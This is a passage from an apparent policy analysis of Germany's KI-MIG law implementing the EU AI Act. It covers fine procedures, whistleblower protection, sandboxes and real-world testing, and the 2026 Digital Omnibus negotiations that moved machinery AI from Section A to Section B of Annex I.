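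A company has two weeks to object to a fine. If the authority maintains its decision, it sends the file to the public prosecutor, who takes over the case. A prosecutor could normally drop the case before it reaches a judge, but section 16(2) requires the consent of the authority that imposed the fine. Without this rule, a prosecutor's office with little experience of AI could end a case that a specialised authority had spent years preparing. The government justified the rule by citing the importance of the fines and the independence of market surveillance. German data protection law has the same rule.

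The authority's veto ends when the case reaches the court, which can still discontinue the proceedings. The company does not have to pay the fine until the decision is final. The same is true of fines from BaFin, although BaFin's orders take effect immediately.

The KI-MIG also omits a useful rule from data protection law, under which a regional court decides on fines of more than 100,000 euros. AI fines go to the local court under the general rules, so a single judge in Bonn, where the Federal Network Agency has its seat, could decide on a fine of 60 million euros.

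### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can test how a program behaves, but the authorities often depend on employees to learn whether the company knew about a fault. Article 2 of the law that introduced the KI-MIG extends the German Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz) to breaches of the AI Act, as Article 87 of the AI Act requires.

Before the change, employees who reported a problem with AI were protected only if the problem also fell into another category, such as a crime or a breach of product safety law. An engineer at the Munich firm who reported that checks for bias were missing might not have been covered. Employees are now protected when they report a breach of any provision of the AI Act.

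The engineer can choose between the firm's internal reporting office, which companies with at least 50 employees must have, and an external one run by the state. The main external office is at the Federal Office of Justice, while BaFin has its own for financial matters. The reporting office must keep the engineer's identity confidential. If the firm dismisses her after the report and she claims the report was the reason, the firm must prove it was not. She must have had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, and she is liable for damages if she knowingly or grossly negligently reports something false.

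The amendment does not make the Federal Network Agency an external reporting office, so an employee who only uses the agency's complaints form may not have the same protection against dismissal. It is safer to report to the Federal Office of Justice first. Going straight to the press is riskier, because the act protects this only in certain cases, such as when the external office has not responded in time or there is an immediate danger to the public.

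## Advice, sandboxes and real-world tests

Sections 12 to 14 of the KI-MIG cover innovation promotion, which is part of the law's name. Under them, the Federal Network Agency offers advice and runs a regulatory sandbox, and the supervisors approve tests of unfinished high-risk systems on real people. The AI Act's requirements stay the same, but a company can find out earlier how they apply to its product.

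### Advice for companies and public bodies

Section 12 makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for general guidance and training on the AI Act, especially for small companies, start-ups and public bodies. The agency also carries out studies, holds specialist events and brings together companies, researchers and authorities that work on AI.

Companies can start with the Bundesnetzagentur's AI Service Desk, which was already running when the law entered into force. According to the agency, the desk provides an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level, information on European guidelines and codes of practice, and help training staff to use AI competently. The agency recommends its "AI compliance compass" to anyone unsure whether the Act applies to them.

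A general tool is enough for the Munich firm's ranking program, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. If the firm also sells a program that only sorts applications by the job they are for, that program may fall outside the high-risk category because it performs a narrow preparatory task. But section 12 does not entitle the firm to an individual answer from the agency.

The agency can advise a public body on whether a particular system counts as AI and whether Annex III makes it high-risk. The university hospital in Leipzig could therefore ask about the sorting program, but only if the responsible ministry in Saxony first signed an agreement with the agency and covered the cost and the staff posts. Otherwise, the hospital would get only the general information. The enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires the agency to publish the main reasons for its conclusion, so the firm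 could at least read the answer to the hospital's question.

The agency's answer would not fully settle the matter, because nothing in section 12 binds the hospital's Saxon supervisor to it. The individual advice also does not cover AI that is high-risk because of the product it is part of, such as diagnostic software.

Robert Kilian, a board member of the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, wanted something similar for companies. In his statement for the March hearing, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) called for a procedure in which a company could discuss an unfinished product with the agency in confidence. Otherwise, he argued, a product could fail shortly before launch because of a requirement its developers would have met if they had known about it earlier. He also suggested regular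 circulars on how the agency interprets the Act, like those BaFin sends to banks. Section 12 includes neither the confidential procedure nor the circulars.

The agency also contributes to technical standards for AI. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In March 2026, about 35 such standards were in development. Kilian complained that membership fees, travel and experts' time effectively keep small companies out of the committees that write them, and that a full set of standards often costs thousands or tens of thousands of euros. He asked for a duty to help German companies take part, but the law only covers the agency's own participation.

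### How the sandbox works

Regulatory sandboxes come from financial supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fostering innovation* traces them to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which introduced one of the first in November 2015 for financial technology start-ups.

In a sandbox under the AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period before the system goes on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Supervisors and certification bodies must give this report positive weight in the conformity assessment. The report can speed up the assessment but does not replace it. Under Article 57, a company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

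Section 13 requires the Federal Network Agency to run at least one sandbox and lets other competent authorities open their own. The AI Act gives priority access to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. Germany adds universities, research institutions and their spin-offs, provided they have a seat or branch in the EU and meet the EU's selection criteria. Their project must be close to practical use, and priority access must help the system reach the European market more easily or quickly. A university team with a working prototype for detecting tumours could qualify, but not one doing basic research on neural networks.

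If the team wants to train its prototype on scans that a hospital took for treatment, section 13 requires the Federal Network Agency to involve the data protection authority. That authority assesses whether the project meets the conditions in Article 59 of the Act, which allows developers to reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain purposes in the public interest, including the detection of disease. They may do so only if anonymised or artificial data would not work, and they must keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. The KI Bundesverband welcomed the authority's involvement as the first institutional link between AI supervision and data protection supervision.

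The association was less happy with the admission procedure and wanted the law to set criteria for choosing participants and a deadline for decisions, because a start-up cannot plan around an application that may stay open indefinitely. The digital economy association BVDW also called for transparent criteria and clear service standards. The enacted section leaves the details to EU implementing acts and to a regulation that the digital ministry may issue without the Bundesrat's consent.

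### What the pilot produced

The AI Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, and the German draft contained the same date. The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU deadline, apparently to 2 August 2027, and section 13 of the enacted German law has no date. When the law entered into force, the Bundesnetzagentur was still setting up its sandbox and had not named a start date or any participants.

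Practical experience so far comes from a simulation, a seven-month pilot project that the agency, the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry began with two medical device companies in May 2025. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), the final report by the Hessian research network ZEVEDI, describes the results.

The sandbox phase lasted about five months. The authorities drew up a schedule for each company instead of the formal plan, and worked through it. No technical testing took place, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The work focused on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device law and data protection law. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

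The pilot is therefore useful evidence about legal guidance and cooperation between authorities, but it doesn't show whether the Federal Network Agency can supervise a technical test. It also involved products that the medical device authorities, not the agency, would supervise on the market.

ZEVEDI concluded that a sandbox should accept only cases that raise a legal question relevant to other companies and hard for a lawyer to answer. The product should be mature enough to test but still open to changes, and the authority should check before admission that suitable data exists. Confidentiality was especially important to the companies because they had to disclose sensitive information. Confidentiality conflicts with the aim of publishing lessons for others, and ZEVEDI left open how a sandbox can use what it learns from one company to guide others without distorting competition.

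These criteria would exclude many companies that hope for help. According to ZEVEDI, a general need for advice is not enough to qualify, and the authority gives guidance on the rules but no legal advice. Johannes Buchheim, who co-led the research, said in a ZEVEDI podcast that the AI Act invites misunderstandings by listing sandboxes under measures to support innovation. The appliedAI Institute also warned against mistaking sandboxes for "compliance boosters" and wanted them to focus on systems that are legally unclear and matter to society.

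Kilian proposed a broader service that would admit whole companies instead of single products and support them free of charge until they had completed the conformity assessment. That would help a start-up more than a report on one legal question, but the agency could take far fewer participants. The Munich firm's question about its sorting program is probably too ordinary for the selective sandbox that ZEVEDI recommends, and the firm can't get individual advice under section 12 either, because that is reserved for public bodies.

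Companies may also stay away because they do not want to show a supervisor their unfinished product. Kilian reported this fear from earlier sandboxes for financial technology. He recommended that the agency set up a separate innovation team and judge it by how many companies complete the sandbox, not by how many breaches it finds. Section 13 does not require a separate team.

North Rhine-Westphalia wants to become the first German state with its own AI sandbox. Its draft law goes further than Kilian's idea by separating supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance. Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, supports the project in principle but expects disputes over responsibility. He also criticises the draft for dividing data protection supervision for no apparent benefit. His objection is convincing, because companies join a sandbox to learn what their future supervisor will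 expect. A separate team within the same authority could protect companies' trust and keep that advantage.

### A test outside the sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Article 60 of the AI Act sets the conditions, and section 14 of the KI-MIG determines who approves and supervises the test. Section 14 covers Annex III systems and AI in Section A products.

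Suppose that in early 2028 the Munich firm has developed a new program that suggests which job applicants to interview. A logistics company agrees to try it on real applications before it goes on sale. On 1 March, the Federal Network Agency receives the firm's test plan, which describes the aim, method, people involved, duration and monitoring.

The agency checks the plan against Article 60(4). Among other things, the article requires that:

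- the firm registers the test in the EU database
- the applicants give their informed consent
- the test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months
- the firm and the logistics company agree on their roles
- qualified people oversee the test
- the logistics company can reverse or disregard the program's suggestions
- vulnerable people, such as applicants with disabilities, have appropriate protection

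If the plan meets the conditions, the agency has to approve it, even if the agency dislikes the product or doubts that anyone will buy it. The agency can refuse if the plan does not explain how a recruiter can still invite someone the program has rejected.

If the firm has heard nothing by the end of 31 March, 30 days after the plan arrived, the law treats the test as approved, and the firm can begin in April if it meets the other conditions. Applicants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the firm to delete their data. The agency can inspect the test without notice, demand changes or stop it. The firm must report serious incidents and, when the test ends, its results.

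### Approval by silence

The 30-day rule comes from the AI Act. Under Article 60(4), a test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, but it still needs an actual authorisation where national law does not provide for tacit approval. Each member state can therefore choose whether to allow tacit approval, and Germany's choice is one the Act permits.

The AI industry argued that the rule would bring speed and certainty. The KI Bundesverband called it a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation. Kilian pointed out that small companies in particular are under pressure from investors to reach the market quickly. In the example, the logistics company can schedule its recruiters for April. Without the rule, it might have to wait months while the firm kept paying its developers.

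The case against the rule is based on the shortage of staff. Kilian himself doubted that 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency would be enough, and noted that Spain's AI supervisor has about 55 employees for a somewhat narrower remit and a much smaller AI industry. In August, Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although staffing was far below the calculated need.

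Neither directs this criticism at section 14, and Kilian supports the 30-day rule. But the rule would do harm in the situation they warn about. If an authority receives more plans than it can read in 30 days, the unread ones go ahead, including any with serious faults.

The AI Act limits the potential harm because the authority's silence replaces only its approval, not the Act's other requirements. The Munich firm would still breach the Act if it tested its program without the applicants' consent. The agency could stop the test, but by then the logistics company might already have rejected some applicants.

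The rule may also be less certain than the industry hopes. Section 14 refers to a provider that has received no "answer" within 30 days, without defining the word. An official could request more documents on day 29 and argue that the request was an answer. If a court agreed, the provider would have to wait for a decision, for which section 14 sets no deadline.

Tacit approval is riskier when the police want to test a system. Section 14 makes no exception for the AI market surveillance chamber, so a test of face recognition software with the Federal Police could also begin if the chamber does not reply within 30 days. For law enforcement, Article 60 of the AI Act waives consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm the people involved and the police delete those people's data afterwards. People who do not know about a test cannot refuse to take part,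 so the chamber's prior review matters more than it does for recruitment software. Since the AI Act leaves tacit approval to national law, the Bundestag could presumably have excluded such tests from the 30-day rule.

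## The dispute over industrial AI and the ten objecting member states

Only the EU can change the AI Act's requirements. In spring 2026, while the Bundestag discussed the German bill, the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating such changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the omnibus to exempt industrial AI from much of the Act.

Parliament wanted to move all 12 product laws from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where they apply mainly through the product law. Germany supported this for industrial products, but other member states, usually counted as ten, objected. In the end, only the machinery law moved.

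### A robot under the original Act and under Parliament's proposal

Suppose a company in Stuttgart builds robot arms for car factories. An AI system monitors the area around each arm through cameras and stops the arm when a worker comes too close. The system keeps learning from the images it records in each factory.

The company has to comply with EU machinery law whichever section that law is in. A new regulation will replace the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The new regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), already has some rules for AI. A self-learning control system must not make the robot go beyond its defined task and area of movement. The system must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must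 be kept for a year. An independent body must check self-learning safety components before they are sold.

Under the original AI Act, the robot's AI system was high-risk because it was a safety component of a Section A product that required that independent check. From August 2027, the company would have had a second set of duties. For example, it would have had to check whether the training pictures included enough people in wheelchairs or dark clothing, whom the system might otherwise fail to recognise. It would also have had to set up a quality management system, monitor the robots after sale and report serious incidents.

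As the deployer, the car factory would also have had to keep the system's logs, assign trained staff to oversee it, and tell the workers about it before switching it on.

If all 12 laws had moved to Section B, the company would still have had to build a safe robot under machinery law. But it would not have had to check the training pictures until the EU added that duty to the law, and the factory's duties under the AI Act would have disappeared. The move would have had the same effect on the camera in the lift and the program that marks tumours on CT scans.

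### Double regulation and its cost

Supporters of the move wanted to end what they called double regulation. According to Heise's *Blockade in Brussels*, they argued that strict product laws already cover what companies such as Siemens and Bosch make, so the AI Act only adds bureaucracy. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the technology association DIGITALEUROPE asked for machinery and radio equipment to be moved to Section B, noting that the Commission itself had proposed this for medical devices.

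The argument is strongest for machinery. The machinery regulation requires the robot's data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, and the AI Act requires its logs to be kept for at least six months. The company would have had to show that it complied with two differently worded laws covering much the same data. The overlap is smaller for lifts, because the EU's lift law dates from 2014 and has no specific rules on AI.

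The original Act already limited the duplication. Under Article 43(3), a single assessment under the product law also covers the AI requirements. EUROGIP presents avoiding a second assessment as a benefit of the change for machinery, but the original Act already largely avoided one for complete robots. Companies could also add the AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems instead of setting up new ones.

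The cost figures in the debate do not show how much the remaining overlap would have cost. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by CECIMO, the European machine tool association, put regulatory compliance costs at around 500 billion euros a year. That estimate covers regulation across the whole EU economy, so it cannot show what the AI Act would cost a robot maker. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a warning that manufacturers and smaller firms would face high costs because AI requirements would come on top of existing product rules.

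A more relevant estimate dates from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission expected compliance to cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification, for a total of between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. It based the estimate on the working time each duty was likely to take. The estimate is an average for all kinds of high-risk AI, so it does not show how much of this work a machine maker already does under machinery law.

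### The case for keeping Section A

Opponents feared that the AI Act would break up into many sets of rules. Under Section B, the EU has to add AI requirements to each product law separately, and the results can differ in wording, strictness and timing. A supplier that sells the same camera system for robots, lifts and cable cars might then have had to follow three versions of what is now one law, which could have raised its costs.

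The other objection was about safety. If the product laws moved first and the AI requirements followed years later, nobody would have to check the training data in the meantime. A group of organisations made a similar point in the *Joint Open Letter AI Omnibus Annex I* (2026), published by the European hospital federation HOPE, and asked the EU to keep Section A and avoid changes that would weaken consumer protection and product safety.

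The supporters could reply that the EU can write the requirements into product law before the move takes effect. Whether the change was dangerous therefore depended on the deadlines and on how closely the new product rules had to follow the AI Act. The final text specifies both for machinery.

### Germany's papers and Parliament's proposal

Germany began lobbying for changes before the Commission published its proposal. Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a ten-page wish list that the government sent to Brussels around late October 2025. This appears to be the position paper of 23 October that Germany mentions in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' written comments. Germany sent further comments on 16 January 2026. In February, it described its views on the latest draft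 as preliminary.

Ireland's comments in the same collection mention a separate German request. Germany, which was itself late in setting up national supervision, wanted member states to have more time to do so, or a pause before the Commission opened infringement proceedings against those that were late. The final regulation does not extend the deadline.

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone duties and simplify the Act. On 13 March 2026, the member states' ambassadors agreed on a common position for the negotiations with Parliament. Parliament's lead committees voted on their position five days later, and the full Parliament confirmed it on 25 March. Parliament's position would move all Section A laws to Section B.

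Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their first trilogue, a closed negotiation, on 26 March. By mid-April, they had provisionally agreed on most of the Omnibus, but not on Annex I.

### The four options and the speech in Hanover

Cyprus held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states. On 17 April, in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), it asked the ambassadors how far they would go to accommodate Parliament. It reported "no support in the Council" for moving all the laws. It warned that the change would largely exempt sectors such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future" and lead to legal fragmentation.

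The presidency offered Parliament a package that left Annex I alone. It would let the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties where a product law had similar ones, narrow the definition of a safety component and require guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures. It would also make clear that companies did not have to manage risks unaffected by the AI, and could keep their choice of assessment procedure. If Parliament wanted more, the ambassadors could choose from four options:

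- Option A: the package and nothing else
- Option B: the package, plus work on standards that combine the AI Act with product law
- Option C: the package, plus a clearer limit on the risks that count for machinery and radio equipment
- Option D: everything in option C, plus the transfer of some laws to Section B, for example the machinery law

Two days later, Merz spoke at the Hannover Messe, Germany's largest industrial fair. He promised to reduce the burden of EU rules on AI and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). He argued that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI because it would raise productivity and, above all, reduce costs.

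Chancellor Merz's demand was vaguer than Parliament's proposal. He distinguished industrial from consumer uses, but Section A covers both. It includes toys as well as pressure equipment, and machinery law applies to robot lawnmowers as well as robot arms in car factories. Exempting only industrial AI would have required a new rule to separate the two, whereas Parliament's proposal would also have covered consumer products such as talking dolls.

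Merz's coalition was also split on the issue. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which relies on a Euractiv report, describes a letter in which Social Democratic lawmakers urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework. They argued that exempting individual sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, especially for consumers.

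The ambassadors were due to discuss the options on 22 April. The next day, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, and that this put them on course for open conflict with Parliament.

### Which states objected, and whether they could have blocked the proposal

The figure of ten objecting states comes from news aggregators, which name Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, names only six of the ten as opponents (Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain), and also names Hungary.

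The agency gave its seven countries as examples, so Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania may well have objected too. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* also cites a working document in which several countries strongly opposed merging the two sections. That confirms written opposition but not the exact number of states, so ten is best treated as an approximate count.

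According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, a second group of ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. Spain is also one of the ten objecting states. Its positions are compatible, because a government can want clearer rules for machinery without wanting to move toys and medical devices out of Section A.

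The ten states on the aggregators' list could not have blocked the proposal alone. The Council normally decides such laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Opponents can therefore block a law if at least four of them together have more than 35 percent of the population, or if 13 states refuse to support it.

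| Group | Population, January 2025 | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The ten states on the list | about 132 million | 29 percent |
| The ten and Hungary | about 141 million | 31 percent |
| The seven named by Agence Europe | about 99 million | 22 percent |
| Needed to block | more than 158 million | more than 35 percent |

Spain accounts for more than a third of the ten states' population. To form a blocking minority, the ten would have needed a large partner such as Poland, Italy or France, or three more states of any size. With Hungary, two more would have been enough.

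The objectors did not need to reach these numbers, because hardly anyone in the Council was defending the full proposal. Taken literally, the presidency's remark about a lack of support applied to Germany too, and the German government's own request, once written in legal terms, was narrower than Parliament's.

### From the failed talks to the final regulation

The trilogue in Strasbourg on 28 April ended without a deal. According to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026), the main disagreements were over industrial AI and the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of people. Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise.

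Some members of Parliament blamed Germany. As Heise reported, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak spoke of a "coup" by the German wing of the centre-right European People's Party, to which Merz's CDU belongs. The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky accused Merz of holding the legislation hostage.

The word "hostage" refers to real pressure to agree quickly. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which were otherwise due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the member states had said in February that they wanted a quick agreement for this reason. A long dispute over Annex I could therefore have left companies facing duties before the technical standards for them were ready. The dispute also held up the ban on nudifier apps.

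At an informal meeting of telecoms ministers in Cyprus on 30 April, Markus Richter, state secretary at the German digital ministry, asked for "a good compromise", according to Agence Europe. He recommended moving the industrial rules and leaving the rest in Section A. This was close to option D, which the ambassadors had apparently rejected eight days earlier.

The negotiators reached an agreement on the night of 6 May and announced it on 7 May. The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that the ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July.

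The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG did and six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

### The robot under the final text

Article 1(41) of the regulation deletes machinery from Section A and adds the machinery regulation to Section B. Some reports described this as an exemption. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, which reproduces a news report, describes an agreement to exclude machinery from the AI Act after calls from Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML. "Relocation" is more accurate than "exemption" for the robot, provided the Commission does its part.

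Under Article 3, the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery regulation by means of delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts itself under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. For the robot, they must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- logs, instructions for use and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
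- quality management
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents

The Stuttgart company should therefore still have to check its training pictures, but under the machinery regulation. The rules must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties for other regulated products begin. Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act within two months, or four if one of them extends the period. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

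Technical standards for AI in machinery may not be ready in time. Until they are, a company can follow the standards written for the AI Act instead, and authorities must then presume that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

| | Original AI Act | Parliament's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to check training data | Directly under the AI Act | Only once the EU adds it to machinery law | The Commission must add it to machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
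| Assessment before sale | Under machinery law, including AI requirements | Under machinery law | Under machinery law, including AI requirements once added |
| Car factory's duties as deployer | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for the robot maker | 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover | Set by national machinery law | Set by national machinery law |

The safeguards leave a gap if the Commission misses the deadline. The AI Act's own duties will not apply to the robot in the meantime, because Article 2(2) now rules them out for high-risk AI in Section B products. The company would have to follow only the machinery regulation's existing rules on AI. EUROGIP also notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

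The table also shows that the delegated acts under the machinery law have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for the robot and its maker, but not its duties for the factory that uses the robot. A factory in Germany still has to comply with German workplace law, which requires employers to protect workers from dangerous equipment and to inform the works council about planned uses of AI. A factory in another member state might have fewer such duties.

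The exception covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in the product. If the factory also used the cameras to rate each worker's speed, that use would fall under employment in Annex III, and the AI Act should apply to it directly.

The move also has a disadvantage for the company, which can use an AI Act sandbox only once the AI requirements are part of machinery law. Section 14 of the KI-MIG does not help it test an unfinished system in a real factory either, because that section covers only Annex III and Section A. The new Article 60a of the AI Act lets member states allow such tests for Section B products, but each state must first set up rules for them and notify the Commission.

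### Who got what

Parliament got one of the 12 laws it wanted to move. The presidency's note makes it possible to compare the two sides' positions in April with the result on other issues too:

| Issue | Parliament | Council | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section A laws | Move all 12 | Move none | Machinery moves, 11 stay |
| AI Office's power over systems built on a developer's own model | Shared with national authorities | Exclusive | Exclusive, with exceptions |
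| Deadline for older AI generators to mark their output | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | Earlier than the Council's | 2 December 2027 | Apparently 2 August 2027 |

The Council dropped its opposition to changing Annex I but got most of the presidency's package. Under the AI Act, a part now counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. This helps makers of all regulated products, including those that stay in Section A. A program that only plans a robot arm's movements to save electricity has no safety function, but it could still be high-risk if a fault could make the arm swing into a walkway.

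The negotiations also changed the package's rules for exempting Section A products from individual AI Act duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies no longer have to follow these duties because product law protects people at least equally well. The presidency had proposed doing this through implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto, but the final text requires delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can stop within three months.

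On the day of the deal, Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the European consumer organisation BEUC saw this mechanism as a back door for further deregulation. That criticism is somewhat overstated for the final text, because the Commission can limit only certain duties, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. But the Commission also makes the first judgment on whether two sets of rules protect people equally well, which gives it considerable discretion.

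BEUC also objected that machines would escape AI supervision and could hurt people when they failed. Whether this objection holds after August 2028 depends on the delegated acts. Until then, the robot's future users lose little protection under the final text, because the postponed AI Act duties would not have applied to the robot before that date.

Germany secured the change for machinery, which mattered most to its industry because machinery is one of the country's largest export sectors. The outcome was close to what Richter had requested on 30 April but fell short of what Merz had promised in Hanover, since the company in Stuttgart will still have to meet requirements modelled on the AI Act. Industrial radio equipment and pressure equipment remain in Section A.

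The objecting states kept 11 of the 12 laws in Section A and secured a text that ties the machinery rules to the AI Act's level of protection. But they conceded a precedent that supporters of further transfers can cite, just as DIGITALEUROPE cited the Commission's proposal on medical devices.

Industry welcomed the deal but did not get everything it had asked for. *AI Act Omnibus*, from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), described the longer deadlines as concrete relief. The federation's position paper, *Digital omnibus on AI*, had asked for a 12-month delay to two of the transparency duties. Providers of older image and text generators got a four-month delay to one of these, the duty to mark their output.

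Medical device makers gained the least from the change to Annex I. Their products stay in Section A for now, and the Commission's separate proposal for them would reopen the dispute over who should write the rules for AI in regulated products. Digital Watch expects further pressure from the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of EU digital law, which may lead to broader deregulation.

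## Whether the German law departs from the EU approach

"Special path" translates the German word *Sonderweg*, which historians used for the theory that Germany's development into a modern state differed fatally from that of Britain or France. The word therefore sounds like an accusation, but there seems to be no traceable publication from April 2026 that applies it to either the KI-MIG or Chancellor Merz's campaign in Brussels. It is better to ask whether each of them is a special path.

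In the campaign, Merz asked for more than the other governments would accept, although Germany was not alone in wanting changes for industry. Whether the KI-MIG departs from the EU approach is harder to judge, because a national law can comply with the AI Act and still differ from those of other member states.

### Required, permitted and doubtful choices

Simmons & Simmons call the KI-MIG a purely organisational and procedural law and find no gold-plating, the lawyers' term for a member state adding its own requirements to EU rules. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this restraint as deliberate German policy.

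The Act gives member states more freedom over who does the supervising. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 16*, written about the 2025 draft, notes that they have discretion over the structure of their authorities. Most of the German choices fall within that discretion:

| German choice | KI-MIG | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Naming supervisors, notifying authorities and a single point of contact | 2, 3, 6 | Required |
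| Penalties for breaches that Article 99 does not list | 15 | Required, but the Act leaves the amount open |
| At least one regulatory sandbox | 13 | Required by 2 August 2027 |
| National register for critical infrastructure | 20 | Required, but the exemption for state bodies is doubtful |
| Product authorities supervise the AI in their products | 2(2) | Permitted, and the default for high-risk systems |
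| BaFin also supervises AI that is not high-risk | 2(3) | Permitted |
| Approval of real-world tests by silence | 14 | Permitted |
| A chamber instead of the data protection authority | 2(5), 4 | Permitted in principle, doubtful in its details |
| The finance ministry can take over cases about customs | 2(7) | Doubtful |
| No fines for public bodies | 17(2) | Probably permitted, but disputed |

The Act requires the register, but Germany's version may have a gap. Article 49(5) of the Act makes no exception for regional authorities, while section 20 of the German law exempts public bodies of the Länder that act as providers. If a city develops its own AI system to control traffic lights, that system may therefore go unregistered unless the city's state sets up a register. The German constitution may explain the exemption, but a member state cannot cite its constitution to excuse a failure to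 carry out EU law.

The dispute about fines for public bodies is over the word "whether". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets member states decide "whether and to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies, while Article 99(8) of the AI Act tells them to lay down only "to what extent". Simmons & Simmons infer that the AI Act may let states set the level of fines but not abolish them. The German government can reply that an extent can be zero, which is a natural reading. But the EU legislators had the GDPR as a model and left out "whether", which a court could take as deliberate.

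The main objection to the chamber still concerns its independence. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* also made the familiar argument that the Act reserves these areas for the data protection authorities, but that argument goes too far.

Simmons & Simmons raise a narrower objection. Article 74(8) allows another authority "designated" under the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in policing. It could be argued that a state can designate only an existing authority, whereas Germany created the chamber specially. Article 70 slightly supports this reading, because it lets states "establish or designate" their ordinary AI authorities. But Simmons & Simmons add that other language versions are more open, and all language versions of an EU law are equally binding. When they differ, courts look at the purpose of the rule. Article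 74(8) is meant to keep supervisors free from government influence, which has little to do with whether the authority already existed.

The supervisors without the chamber's guarantees, including the rest of the Federal Network Agency, may not be independent enough for the AI Act. Article 70(1) requires every AI authority to act independently and impartially, but legal scholars disagree about whether this means the "complete independence" required of a data protection authority. The Act's structure suggests a lower standard, because Article 74(8) would hardly need to refer to a separate directive for the police and the courts if Article 70(1) already required complete independence everywhere.

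The KI-MIG has no binding procedure for resolving disagreements between German authorities. This does not depart from the EU approach either, because the AI Act does not require such a procedure within a member state. Simmons & Simmons contrast the KI-MIG with the GDPR, under which a European board can settle disputes between data protection authorities.

### Supervision in six other member states

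Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands were among the ten states that reportedly objected to moving industrial AI out of the Act's direct reach. Italy, France and Ireland were not. The table compares their supervisory structures with Germany's:

| State | Lead authority | Number of authorities | Role of the data protection authority | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
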